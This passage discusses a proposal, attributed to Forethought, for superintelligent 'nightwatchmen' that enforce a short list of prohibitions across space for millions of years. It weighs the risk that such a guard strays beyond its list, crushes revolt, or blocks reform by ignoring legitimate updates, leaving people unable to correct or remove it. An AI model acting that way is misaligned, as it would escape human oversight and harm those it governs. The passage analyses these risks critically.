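Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to enforce only a short list of prohibitions and otherwise leave people to govern themselves. It would probably oppose the whole scheme if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would stick to the list. That is the right condition, but it is very difficult to meet, because the guarantee would have to hold for a superintelligence that the inhabitants could not overpower, in billions of places, for millions of years.

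If a nightwatchman failed, its victims would have little hope of rescue. People have usually got rid of bad governments through revolt, reform or defeat by outsiders. A nightwatchman could crush any revolt, and it could block reform by ignoring legitimate updates. If defenders have the advantage in space, which would help a good regime hold off alien replicators, outsiders could not easily remove a cruel one either.

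Forethought accepts that its proposal would lock in a set of rules. Rules that were too broad or too hard to change could end moral progress, but somebody would find a way round rules that were too narrow or too easy to change. The proposal would let the nightwatchmen switch themselves off once the expansion of space had separated the galaxies, because a disaster in one could no longer reach another. But a replicator released after the switch-off could still spread to every star in its own galaxy, since those stars would remain within reach of one another.

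Both Stone and Forethought would delay interstellar expansion to allow time for careful thought. A commenter on the nightwatchman proposal also recommends increasing everyone's resources tenfold, seeing what goes wrong, and repeating this about seven more times before anybody leaves the Solar System. These experiments could expose many faults while people were still close enough to correct them, but they could not show how a guard would behave after a thousand years without help or supervision.
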